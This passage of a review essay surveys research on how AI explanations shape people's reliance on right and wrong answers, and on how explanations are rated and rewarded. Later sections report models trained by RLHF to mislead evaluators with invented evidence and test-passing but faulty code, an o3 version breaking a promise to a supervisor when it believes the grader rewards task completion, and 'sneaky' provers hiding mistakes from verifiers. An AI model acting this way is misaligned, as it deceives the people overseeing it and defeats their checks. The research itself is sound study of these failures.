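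The changes from row to row are more informative. Explanations mostly moved the criterion, as people agreed with Theta more whether it was right or wrong. A rough calculation puts the small rise in *d′* well within sampling error. Sources raised *d′* by about half a standard deviation, more than chance would easily explain, and hardly moved the criterion. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increase reliance on right and wrong answers alike, while sources increase it for right answers and reduce it for wrong ones. The effect of explanations on wrong answers, from 78 to 83 percent, is small and would be weak evidence on its own. The conclusion about explanations therefore depends on the overall rise in agreement and the lack of clear evidence that this rise differed between right and wrong answers.

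Explanations had much larger effects on how people felt. On a seven-point scale, ratings of how well Theta had justified its answer rose from below 3 to 5.5, and the average was almost the same for wrong answers (5.51) as for right ones (5.52). People also became more confident in their own final answers. When Theta was wrong, explanations reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65 to 28 percent, so they may discourage questions that would expose an error.

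Participants clicked on a source in about a quarter of the cases where they had one, and 189 of the 308 never clicked. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked gave the right answer 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had sources but didn't click. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful in other ways. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which is not true of every chatbot's citations. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations increased trust even when they gave an answer little support.

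ChatGPT contradicted itself in three of its 12 explanations of wrong answers and in none of its explanations of right answers. In one contradictory explanation, it stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 70 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83 percent of the time when it didn't. The researchers didn't plant the contradictions, so the three questions may have been easier to doubt for other reasons. Even so, people usually accepted the answer with the contradiction on the screen. If a model contradicted itself less, people would have fewer of these clues and would find its remaining wrong answers harder to detect.

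Kim and colleagues had also watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Its first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in nine of them. The participants then retried the same questions with suggested follow-up requests, such as "Explain step by step". They gave the same answer as before in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

### Evidence in the same window

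Following a link takes effort, so people might check more if the evidence were already in front of them. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested a fact-checking system on 208 people. Each person saw eight claims, for example that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. The system judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. People could open two documents in the same window with a click. They then chose either to use the AI's verdict or to do more research.

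The researchers varied the text beneath the verdict. One group read the reasons for the verdict, and another read the reasons for how certain the system was, such as two conflicting passages. A control group read a sentence that only repeated the verdict and the percentage.

| Text beneath the verdict | Used the verdict when right | Used the verdict when wrong | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
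| Verdict and certainty repeated | 73% | 36% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |

The text made no significant difference to how often people used right or wrong verdicts, and *d′* was about 1.0 in all three groups. Warren and colleagues had expected the reasons for the certainty to work best. One of them, Sun, had helped develop the method that produced these reasons, so the researchers had no obvious motive for finding that they made no difference. However, each percentage is based on around 275 verdicts, so an effect of several points in either direction could have gone undetected.

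Participants still rated the reasons for the verdict as more useful than the repeated verdict (5.1 compared with 4.7 out of 7). They also opened less of the evidence when they had an explanation, presumably because it served as a summary. The reduced checking did no measurable harm in this experiment, but it could if a system's summaries misrepresented the documents.

The evidence may be why people did so much better here than in the experiment by Palod and colleagues. Almost everyone opened at least some of it, and people named it more often than anything else as the basis for their decisions. But all three groups had the evidence, so the experiment can't show what difference it made. The tasks also differ in difficulty. Choosing "do more research" is easier than declaring an answer wrong, and most adults can follow a document about windmills better than an integral. In early trials, some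 people read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question from whether the claim was true to whether to use the AI's verdict, and added a limit of five minutes per claim.

People who trusted the system more said they used its explanations more and the evidence less. The paper's other result on trust appears to contain a mistake. It reports that people who trusted the AI more followed it more often overall (a correlation of 0.43), but also that this correlation was negative in each of the three groups. Both could be true only if the groups differed greatly in trust and in how often they followed the AI, and the researchers found no such differences.

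### Longer answers and hedged answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 participants to read a model's answer to an exam or trivia question, with an explanation, and estimate the chance that the answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model assigned to its answer, which chatbot users don't normally see. In an illustration from the paper, the model gives its answer a 46 percent chance of being correct and the reader estimates 95 percent.

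People's estimates of whether a model is right can fall short of the model's own probabilities in two ways. The calibration gap is how much less closely their estimates match the model's real accuracy, and the discrimination gap is how much worse they are at separating right answers from wrong ones. These correspond roughly to overconfidence and sensitivity. When people read the models' default explanations, they overestimated how often the models were right.

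The researchers then had the models write short, medium and long explanations, opening with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. This fits the other experiments, since people noticed length but could not use it to judge whether the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old, but length could mislead readers of a newer model's answers in the same way.

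Both gaps narrowed when the explanation's opening words matched the model's internal probability, expressing doubt when that probability was low. This helped because the internal probability is a fairly good guide to whether the model is right, and the default explanations hadn't conveyed it.

A hedge or warning that appears equally often with right and wrong answers would only move the criterion the other way, making people more suspicious of everything. Some remedies for overreliance seem to do this. Palod and colleagues describe a study by Bo and colleagues in which several interventions for users of language models reduced overreliance but did not improve people's ability to rely on the right answers and reject the wrong ones. Another remedy is cognitive forcing, in which people must commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, it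 may reduce overreliance but takes effort. Whether it improves discrimination should depend on how good people's own answers are.

### Do empty explanations make judgement worse?

If people took any text in the form of an explanation as a sign that the answer was right, an empty explanation would increase overreliance. In the photocopier experiment, an empty reason worked as well as a real one when the favour was small, which suggests that this could happen. A direct test would compare an answer that comes with empty text with the same answer on its own, but none of the experiments in this section did this.

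| Experiment | Comparison group saw | Other groups saw |
|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | Answer and confidence score | Highlighted phrases or a short argument |
| Palod and colleagues | Answer only | Explanations with content |
| Kim and colleagues | A one-sentence answer | Explanations with content, sources or both |
| Warren and colleagues | Empty text | Explanations with content |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Shorter explanations | Longer explanations |

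The first three experiments include a group with no explanation, but all the explanations they tested had some content. They can therefore show that explanations shift people towards agreement, but not whether the content or the mere presence of text is responsible. Warren and colleagues did test an empty text, a sentence that only repeated the verdict, but they compared it only with informative text. Decisions were similar, which would be the case whether both kinds of text were harmless or both increased overreliance equally. All participants could also read the evidence, and those given the empty text read more of it, which could have offset any harm.

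The experiment by Steyvers and colleagues comes closest to testing the effect of padding. Extra text made people more confident in the answers even though the answers were no better. But even the shortest version was an explanation, and the longer ones may have contained additional facts.

In signal-detection terms, empty text can't directly raise sensitivity, because it is the same for right and wrong answers. It could do harm by moving the criterion towards acceptance, or by lowering sensitivity if it leads people to skip a check they would otherwise have made. The harm probably also depends on how easily people can tell that the text is empty. Warren's control group complained about the lack of information, so many of them evidently saw that their text was empty. The explanation of sparking candy that mentioned "charged leptons" was harder to recognise as empty, and a fluent paragraph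 that restates the answer in technical language would be too.

A suitable experiment would have at least three groups. One would see only the AI's answer, one would see the answer with an uninformative explanation, and one would see the answer with an informative explanation of the same length. The AI would be wrong often enough for the researchers to measure how often people accept wrong answers as well as right ones, and the researchers would also record how much people checked. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the explanation's form, and comparing the last two would show the effect of its content.

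### When the overseer is a model

Companies increasingly use one language model to check the work of another. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applied the same signal-detection analysis to five models doing this kind of checking. Each model checked restaurant recommendations for 19 requests, such as one for a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. Half of the recommendations broke one of the conditions, and the material always included the customer review that revealed the problem. The researchers varied the account of how the recommendation was made, from no account to an eight-step trace with a claim that everything had been verified.

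The models rejected at least 99 percent of the flawed recommendations regardless of the trace's content. But as the trace became more detailed, the share of correct recommendations they accepted fell from 61 to 40 percent, and overall accuracy fell from 80 to 70 percent. (The paper counts rejecting an error as a hit, so its hit and false-alarm rates mean something different from those above.) Almost all of the decline came from a shift in criterion towards rejecting recommendations. The shift was concentrated in three open-weight models, while the judgments of two versions of Claude Opus barely changed.

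The layout of the evidence was part of the cause. In one version of the task, nothing showed which restaurant a review described, and this accounted for about 60 percent of the reasons the models gave for rejecting correct work. Labelling each review removed that reason and many of the wrong rejections. Even with labels, the three susceptible models became more likely to reject work as the trace grew, often because no review confirmed some condition.

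These results are evidence only about models. No human judged the same recommendations, and in Kim's experiment explanations made people more accepting, not less. The errors were also easy to find, so a persuasive trace might still hide a subtler error from a model. A company that replaces human reviewers with a model would therefore need to measure how often the model accepts the company's flawed work and how often it rejects its good work.

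## What ratings and automated scores of explanations measure

Running an experiment on every version of an explanation would be slow and expensive, so developers mostly use quicker measures. *XAI-Arena* (2026) describes a system in which language models score explanations of AI decisions. According to the paper, earlier work typically used human raters or proxy measures to assess the quality of such explanations. The table lists five common measures, starting with the one furthest from a direct test of understanding.

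| Measure | How researchers compute it | What could raise it without helping anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction or clarity rating | Average of readers' answers on a scale, often 1 to 5 | A confident tone or irrelevant jargon |
| Expert rubric | Points from a specialist for each item on a checklist | Text written to match the checklist |
| LLM judge | Points from a language model that reads the explanation | Extra length, or text by the same model |
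| Simulatability | Correct predictions of a system's behaviour with the explanation, minus those without it | Text that gives away the tested cases |
| Success on the reader's task | Change in a test score, or in the time or steps a task takes | Text that supplies the answers to the test |

### Ratings by readers

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026), 128 people looked at seven charts showing which inputs influenced a model's prediction. One was a photograph of a circuit board with the areas that most influenced the model's assessment of defects marked in yellow. Everyone saw all seven charts twice, once without an explanation and once with one by GPT-5.6 Sol, and half saw the explained set first. After each chart, participants rated their understanding of how the model worked and their trust in its prediction from 1 to 5.

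With the explanations, average perceived understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 and average trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Both increases were highly significant, and perceived understanding rose for all seven charts. But Truss and colleagues did not test what participants had understood, for example by asking how a patient's predicted risk would change if one input were different. They recommend that people who build such systems for high-stakes settings also use comprehension checks, error-detection tasks and measures of reliance.

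Better understanding of the charts is only one possible reason the ratings rose. The circuit-board text told readers that in an earlier study such heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82 to 93 percent. The researchers' prompt had asked for accuracy improvements of this kind. The figure gives readers a reason to trust the system but doesn't help them see how the model assessed this board. People also spent only about 5 percent longer on pages with an explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. They may have skimmed the text, or read it and spent less time on the chart.

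Truss and colleagues calculate that nearly all of the increase in trust (0.24 of 0.26 points) was associated with the increase in perceived understanding. This can't show that understanding produced the trust, because each person rated both at the same time. Someone who liked the text would have rated both higher. The researchers acknowledge this, and add that a logical-sounding explanation could create an illusion of understanding.

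Even different ratings of the same explanations can be unrelated. People who rated the explanations as more helpful did not report larger gains in understanding from them (correlation −0.01).

Sometimes the raters are not the intended readers. Deriyeva and Paassen (2025), in *Evaluation of LLM-based Explanations for a Learning Analytics Dashboard*, asked 12 people with university teaching experience to rate explanations of a dashboard that shows students their progress. They rated a language model's explanations 1.3 standard deviations higher than those by human teachers. No student read either version. The model's texts were also more extensive and detailed, so the raters may have been rewarding length.

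### Ratings beside test scores

Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, collected ratings and test answers for the same texts. They took 50 abstracts from biomedical journals, each with a human-written summary for lay readers. GPT-4 wrote six more summaries of each abstract, some with instructions to favour a quality such as simplicity. 150 online workers without medical training read summaries without knowing who had written them. The paper plots the average scores but doesn't give the numbers, so the table shows only the direction of each difference.

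| Measure | AI summaries compared with human-written ones |
|---|---|
| Rated simplicity, coherence, informativeness and faithfulness | No significant difference |
| Rated background information | Lower for one of the six AI versions |
| Readability formulas | Easier to read |
| Multiple-choice questions on the study | Fewer correct answers |
| Free recall | No significant difference |

Readers rated the two kinds of summary about equally but answered more questions correctly with the human-written ones. They rated simplicity and coherence just after answering the questions, when they should have had a fair idea of how well they had understood. They gave the lowest simplicity ratings to the summaries that GPT-4 had been told to simplify.

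The readability formulas pointed the wrong way. One of them, the Flesch-Kincaid grade, estimates the years of schooling a reader needs:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

Cutting every 20-word sentence in half lowers this grade by 3.9 years, even if the text loses the "because" that connected the halves.

The evidence for a gap in comprehension has limits too. Readers had the summary in front of them while they answered the three questions, so the test measures how well they could use the text rather than what they learned from it. A different language model wrote the questions, and the method description does not specify whether that model worked from the abstract or the human-written summary. If it used the summary, readers of that version would have had an advantage. In their discussion, Guo and colleagues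 also cite recall as evidence for the human-written summaries, but their results show no significant difference in recall, and some AI versions scored slightly higher.

Still, in a subset with stricter quality checks, readers who rated a summary one standard deviation higher tended to score about 0.04 to 0.05 higher on the questions, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer could therefore learn a little from ratings about whether a reader has followed a text, but could miss a real difference between two ways of writing it.

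Randomized trials of AI feedback show a similar gap between students' ratings and their performance. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar et al., 2026) summarises a 2024 trial in which 459 upper-secondary students learning English revised an essay with either GPT-3.5's comments or only a general instruction to revise. Students rated the comments as more useful than the instruction by 1.19 standard deviations. Those who got the comments wrote revisions that were 0.19 standard deviations better, and their next essay, on a new topic, was 0.13 better, which was not statistically significant. In another trial, programming students received feedback from GPT-4o, and 81 percent called it very or extremely useful. The students who had received it later worked faster without it than students who had never had it, but scored no higher.

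Choosing between two texts can exaggerate a difference even more than rating them. In *KnowledgeGain*, Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026) compared science news articles from two AI systems, one of which they had trained on articles selected for how much they seemed likely to teach readers. People preferred that system's articles in 87 percent of comparisons. For other measures, readers answered six questions before reading an article and again afterwards, without looking back at it.

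| | Comparison system | System trained on selected articles |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before reading | 41.0% | 42.4% |
| Correct after reading | 85.5% | 88.1% |
| Learning gain, in percentage points | 44.6 | 45.7 |
| Normalized gain | 0.72 | 0.78 |

The difference in learning gain, about one percentage point, was far from significant. Normalized gain, which divides a reader's improvement by the most they could have improved, was barely significant (*p* = 0.048). For example, a reader who goes from 40 to 80 percent gains 40 of a possible 60 points, a normalized gain of 0.67. The preferred articles probably taught slightly more, but the 87 percent figure gave no indication of how small the difference was.

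### Expert rubrics

With a rubric, raters score an explanation against a checklist instead of giving an overall impression. Chen, Haldar and colleagues wrote one for feedback given to beginners who had tried to describe in plain English what a piece of code does. Raters gave each message 0, 1 or 2 points for acknowledging what the student got right, identifying an error, suggesting an improvement, not giving away the answer, and using a conversational tone.

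One student, for instance, described a function that returns the mean of a list as computing "the average of the function". A teaching assistant replied that the average was of the function's parameter. The reply got full marks for identifying the error and for guidance, but none for concealment because it gave the student the missing detail.

Three of the researchers scored 360 messages without knowing their source. The 90 messages written by OpenAI's o1 averaged 8.5 out of 10, while nine teaching assistants' averages ranged from 6.0 to 9.6. The model was more consistent, with 79 percent of its messages scoring at least 8, compared with 62 percent of the assistants'.

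To check whether a rubric gives similar results in different hands, researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed agreement between two raters, $p_o$, for the agreement they would reach by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose two raters each give full marks for tone to 95 percent of messages. They would agree on 90.5 percent by chance, so an actual agreement of 93 percent gives a kappa of only 0.26. Something like this happened in the study, where raters agreed on tone more than 90 percent of the time but two of the three pairs had a kappa of about 0.25. For the total score, kappa was between 0.55 and 0.58, which is moderate. (The study used a version that counts large disagreements more heavily.)

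No student in this study received any of the messages, so agreement between experts doesn't establish that a high-scoring message helps. The criteria come from earlier research on feedback, which is a good reason to expect some connection between a message's score and how much it helps. Both o1 and the assistants had instructions that reflected the five criteria, so a high score partly measures how well they followed instructions. Longer messages also tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.50 across the ten writers), though with so few writers this could be chance.

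### Scores from language models

An LLM judge is a language model that is given an explanation and a rubric and returns a score. *XAI-Arena* cites studies that found moderate to strong correlations between such scores and human judgments. But those studies compare the scores with people's opinions, so a judge that matched human ratings perfectly would also reproduce their faults.

AI judges also introduce scoring errors. When o1 applied the feedback rubric, it agreed with the human raters less than the raters agreed with each other (kappa between 0.31 and 0.41). It scored its own messages higher than the human raters did and the teaching assistants' messages lower. A developer who used o1's scores to decide whether to replace the assistants would have overestimated o1's advantage over them.

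LLM judges may also be too tolerant of long or complicated text. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) compared three LLM judges with 12 people on 24 explanations of why a program had failed. The judges and the people mostly agreed on whether an explanation identified the cause and suggested what to do, but the judges passed about 90 percent of the texts for brevity, while the people passed 58 percent. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* found that its judge gave high scores to explanations from which people learned poorly, and attributes the mismatch to criteria that did not penalise explanations too complex for the learner.

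Other automated scores compare an explanation with a reference text. ROUGE, a common one, counts how many words and phrases the two share. Guo and colleagues checked whether ten automated scores predicted readers' answers to the comprehension questions. ROUGE had no relationship with those answers. The only score with a significant relationship was QAEval, which writes questions from a reference text and checks whether a model can find the answers in the summary. Two scores that estimate how well the sentences fit together came close to significance.

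QAEval may do better because it resembles the test readers took. A summary that leaves out the main result will score badly on a question about it, however fluent it is. But a model can extract an answer from a sentence that would confuse a layperson, so QAEval measures whether the information is present more than whether a reader can understand it.

Soós and colleagues similarly compared normalized gain with judges' ratings of accuracy, completeness, relevance and clarity, and with measures of overlap. The correlations were all between −0.02 and 0.30, but these estimates are rough because the study covered only 20 topics.

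### Predicting what a system will do

Simulatability is a measure for explanations of a system's behaviour. In a forward test, people predict what the system will do with a given input. In a counterfactual test, they see one case and predict how changing the input would change the output. The score is how much better they predict than people who had the same information without the explanation.

Researchers need to choose the test cases carefully, because an explanation that mentions the system's output makes a forward test on that case trivial, and people can predict many outputs from common sense. High simulatability also doesn't mean that the system is right. Someone might learn to predict a faulty medical model perfectly without noticing its faults.

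Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested explanations on five tasks related to simulatability and reliance. The system was a model that forecasts a French household's electricity use for the coming week from the previous seven weeks, the time of year and public holidays. A standard method called SHAP divides each forecast $f(x)$ into a base value $\phi_0$ and a contribution $\phi_i$ from each input:

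$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i$$

In an invented example, a forecast of 200 kilowatt-hours consists of a base of 170, plus 20 because it is winter, plus 15 because last week's use was high, minus 5 for everything else. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each turned breakdowns like this into short prose explanations for 60 weeks, 120 in total. In an earlier study by the same group, LLM judges gave explanations produced this way average scores of 4.3 and 4.7 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence.

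GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which had written the explanations, also acted as the readers in all five tasks, in place of people. They made 2,730 judgments in total. In the table, readers "without" an explanation still saw the forecast, the inputs and the SHAP values. On most tasks they also saw the forecasting model's general error statistics. Confidence is on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Task | Correct without | Correct with | Confidence without | Confidence with |
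|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% | 3.81 | 3.92 |
| The same, with a placebo group | 45.0% | 47.9% | 3.81 | 3.95 |
| Predict how changed inputs alter the forecast | 53.3% | 57.9% | 3.97 | 4.00 |
| Estimate the error after five worked examples | 36.4% | 40.5% | 3.57 | 3.57 |
| Recognise a reliable forecast | 95.0% | 98.3% | 3.98 | 3.99 |
| Recognise an unreliable forecast | 30.0% | 15.0% | 3.82 | 3.89 |

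The last two rows belong to one task. Lukassen and colleagues call the first task forward simulatability, though readers could see the forecast and had to judge how far off it was. In the fourth task, only the worked examples came with explanations, so it comes closest to testing learning.

None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy, but this does not show that they had no effect. The uncertainty range for the first task runs from about 25 percent correct, which would be a fall, to about 51 percent, which would be a rise. Lukassen and colleagues also calculated the probability that the effect was smaller than about five percentage points in either direction, which they considered too small to matter. They required a probability of 95 percent to treat an effect as practically zero. For the explanation together with the SHAP values and error statistics, compared with none of these,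 the probability was 34.8 percent.

The paper's claim that explanations inflate confidence also needs qualification, because the explanation had only a small effect on both tasks. On the first task, confidence rose from 3.33 with only the forecast and inputs to 3.92 with everything, but most of that increase came from the SHAP values and error statistics. The explanation added 0.11 points, which was not significant (*p* = 0.62). On the second task, the explanation added 0.14 points, which was significant (*p* = 0.002).

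The placebo was an explanation of a different week, so it had the right form but its content was misleading rather than empty. Readers given the placebo were correct 45.8 percent of the time, and their confidence averaged 3.90. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raised confidence regardless of its content. Their results are compatible with this, but the increase in confidence with the placebo just missed significance (*p* = 0.051), and failing to find a difference between real and placebo texts doesn't show that they had the same effect.

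The clearest result comes from the last task, in which the researchers altered the past consumption figures so that winter weeks looked low and summer weeks high, making the forecasts unreliable. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 then explained these forecasts as if nothing were wrong. Readers caught half as many of the unreliable forecasts with the explanations as without them. They also accepted slightly more of the reliable ones, and a signal-detection calculation from the table gives a sensitivity of about 1.1 with or without an explanation. So the explanations seem to have made readers more likely to accept any forecast, without changing how well they could tell good forecasts from bad.

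### Language models in place of readers

Lukassen and colleagues suggest that the gap between quality and usefulness may be larger for people than for models, because people are typically more susceptible to fluent text. It could also be smaller. The explanations put into words SHAP values that the models had already received and could interpret. Many people can't interpret these values, so the prose might give them information they lacked. In the experiments on learning, explanations seemed to help most when they supplied missing information.

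Soós and colleagues found that a model imitated readers poorly. Their student simulator answered the same questions as 30 undergraduates, before and after reading about a scientific study. When the model simply answered the questions, its rate of correct answers differed from the students' by 61 percentage points on average, and it never chose "I do not know". Telling it to play different kinds of student hardly helped.

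The researchers then made the model write a short memory of the text and answer from that alone. They also encouraged it to answer "don't know" when unsure, and had it assign a probability to each option instead of choosing one. This brought the overall mix of right, wrong and "don't know" answers close to the students'. But the average error on individual questions was still 33 points, and the simulated learning gains correlated with the real ones at only 0.26. In the later comparison of the two AI systems, the simulator correctly predicted which would teach more, but put the normalized gains at about half their real size. Soós and colleagues therefore use it to screen drafts and not to replace tests on people.

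### Success on the reader's own task

The most direct measure of an explanation is whether readers do better at the task they wanted it for. A score can approximate this without a new experiment for each text if it models what a reader would do next. In *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026) built such a score for directions through a maze.

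Fifty people who could see the whole of each of 24 maps wrote messages to guide a partner to a hidden treasure. The partner would see only the area around them. To score a message, a language model translated it into instructions for a simulated agent, which tried to reach the treasure several times. The utility of message *e* on map *w* was

$$U(e,w) = -\alpha\,\text{Replan} - \beta\,\text{Len} + \gamma\,\text{Succ}$$

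where Replan is the average number of times the agent had to go back for a new translation, Len is the length of its shortest successful path, Succ is the share of attempts that succeeded, and the Greek letters are weights. With invented weights of 1, 0.1 and 10, a message that needs one new translation, gives a shortest path of 20 steps and succeeds 90 percent of the time scores −1 − 2 + 9 = 6. One that needs three, gives a path of 30 steps and succeeds 40 percent of the time scores −3 − 3 + 4 = −2.

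For each map, Zhou and colleagues chose three messages, with low, medium and high scores. Another 50 people rated how helpful the messages were, and the average rating rose by about 18 points from each score level to the next. The score predicted these ratings much better than message length did.

Message quality also predicted performance. Among 150 people who navigated with the messages, each increase of one quality level shortened the path by about 3.7 steps. With messages of any quality, people took 7.7 fewer steps on average than a separate group of 50 who had none. The comparison between quality levels is stronger evidence than the comparison between groups, because each person received messages of all three levels on different maps. The benefit varied from map to map.

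In this study, the computed score, people's ratings and people's performance were consistent. Raters probably did well because they could look at the map and check where a message would lead. A layperson reading a medical summary has no similar way to check it. The three messages for each map also differed a lot in quality, and ratings may be less reliable for choosing between two good messages.

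People wrote all the messages, so the experiment doesn't test AI explanations. It also measured how well people followed directions, not whether they could find the treasure again without them. Optimising for the simulated agent could favour messages that work for the agent but not for people. Among the messages that only people rated highly, 60 percent gave exact numbers of steps, which often confused the agent. The messages that worked only for the agent were half as long and seemed uninformative to people.

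### What a sound measurement needs

Tests can mislead, just as ratings can. In *ReLay* (2026), three medical annotators each picked the best comprehension questions about a set of abstracts from lists written by GPT-4o, and their selections overlapped by only 41 percent before discussion. A summary's score could therefore depend on whose questions were used. The wording of a question matters too. *Large Language Models’ Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* counts "Do you know your diagnosis?" as a factual recall question, but the answer is another self-rating unless the patient has to state the diagnosis.

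To find out whether an explanation improves understanding, researchers need at least the following:

- A control text of about the same length. To test an analogy, this would be a plain account of the same facts. To test whether the content of an explanation matters, it would be a text in the same form that adds no information.
- An unaided test. Readers answer new problems without the explanation in front of them, and the researchers write the questions from the subject matter before anyone writes the explanations. For overseers, who normally keep the explanation in view, the equivalent is to judge a mix of right and wrong answers.
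- A delay. Some readers take the test at once and others a week or more later, because an immediate test also gives credit for what people are about to forget.
- Confidence as a separate result. Readers predict their score before the test, and the researchers report the predictions and the scores side by side.
- Enough people. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations four times out of five takes about 400 people in each group, more than almost any of the laboratory experiments had.

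A developer can't test every draft this way. But after testing a few dozen explanations, they could check whether a rating or an LLM judge ranks them in the same order. If it does, they could use that score instead of the test, but only for similar texts and readers.

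## Training models to explain usefully

Developers can use any score for explanations as a reward in reinforcement learning, but doing so makes the score's flaws more serious. A rating that slightly favours confident text may do little harm when researchers compare two drafts, but a model trained on that rating for thousands of steps can end up writing far more confidently. Researchers have tried four kinds of reward.

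| Reward | What earns a high score | A shortcut | What researchers tested on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | People, or a model that imitates them, rate the answer highly | Sounding right | How well they judged the answers |
| Ease of checking | A small model recognises a correct solution as correct | Hiding a mistake where the small model won't notice it | How well they judged the solutions |
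| Prediction | The explanation fits what the model does | A rule so vague that it fits everything | Nothing |
| Later performance | A simulated student does better afterwards | Giving the student the answer | Expert ratings of one tutor, but no learning |

### Approval

Most chatbots have been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and its predictions become the reward. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how this training affects people's ability to catch mistakes.

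In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it on their own test cases.

| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training |
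|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, ratings of general chatbot answers | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. (The programming reward only imitated approval. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest ones.)

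In the first row, people ended up less accurate than chance, so they can't just have become more willing to agree. Overall approval rose by 6 points and acceptance of wrong answers by 24. If the model was right about half the time, acceptance of right answers must have fallen by about 12 points. This estimate is rough because the figures for wrong answers cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

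The trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and its arguments for wrong answers were more often internally consistent. It also wrote tangled programs that failed the full set of tests but passed the tests evaluators thought of. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model misled people far less often when it was wrong, so the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

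The models were small and are now old, and the programming result is barely significant (*p* = 0.049). Evaluators with more time might have caught more mistakes. A current model would make fewer errors on these tasks, but rewarding it for approval would still encourage it to make the remaining errors convincing.

Newer evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can teach a model to pursue what its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents stating that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained a second copy on documents stating the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish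 only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

A version from late in the run broke the promise 87 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9 percent when they described one that rewards honesty. An earlier version broke it 40 and 24 percent of the time, respectively. The later version's behaviour depended much more on what the grader supposedly rewarded. This trend varied in strength between tasks, and none of the tasks was to explain something to a reader. But a model that writes for its grader will produce useful explanations only if the grader can recognise them.

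### Ease of checking

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its solutions hard to follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on grade-school mathematics. Its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible. The researchers gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the contractors made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the heavily trained model as on solutions from a less heavily trained one.

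A prover-verifier game also rewards solutions for being easy to check. The prover is a large model that writes solutions, and the verifier is a much smaller one (in the main experiment, a thousandth of the size in computing terms). Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The prover writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier rates highly. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier rates highly.

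The sneaky solutions then become training examples for the next verifier, so old tricks stop working. Ideally, the helpful prover produces only correct solutions, the verifier accepts all of them, and no sneaky prover can produce an incorrect solution that the verifier accepts.

In an example from OpenAI, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In an early round, a sneaky solution correctly made Shawna 9 but gave 5 times 9 as 36. A later one multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. Its arithmetic is all correct, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the mistake.

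Contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as training went on. By the end, the model solved many more problems, yet contractors did as well on its solutions as on the human-like ones it wrote before training. They got worse at judging sneaky solutions, but Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

The model trained to make its solutions easier to check gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the accuracies at 60 percent for the first model and 80 percent for the second.

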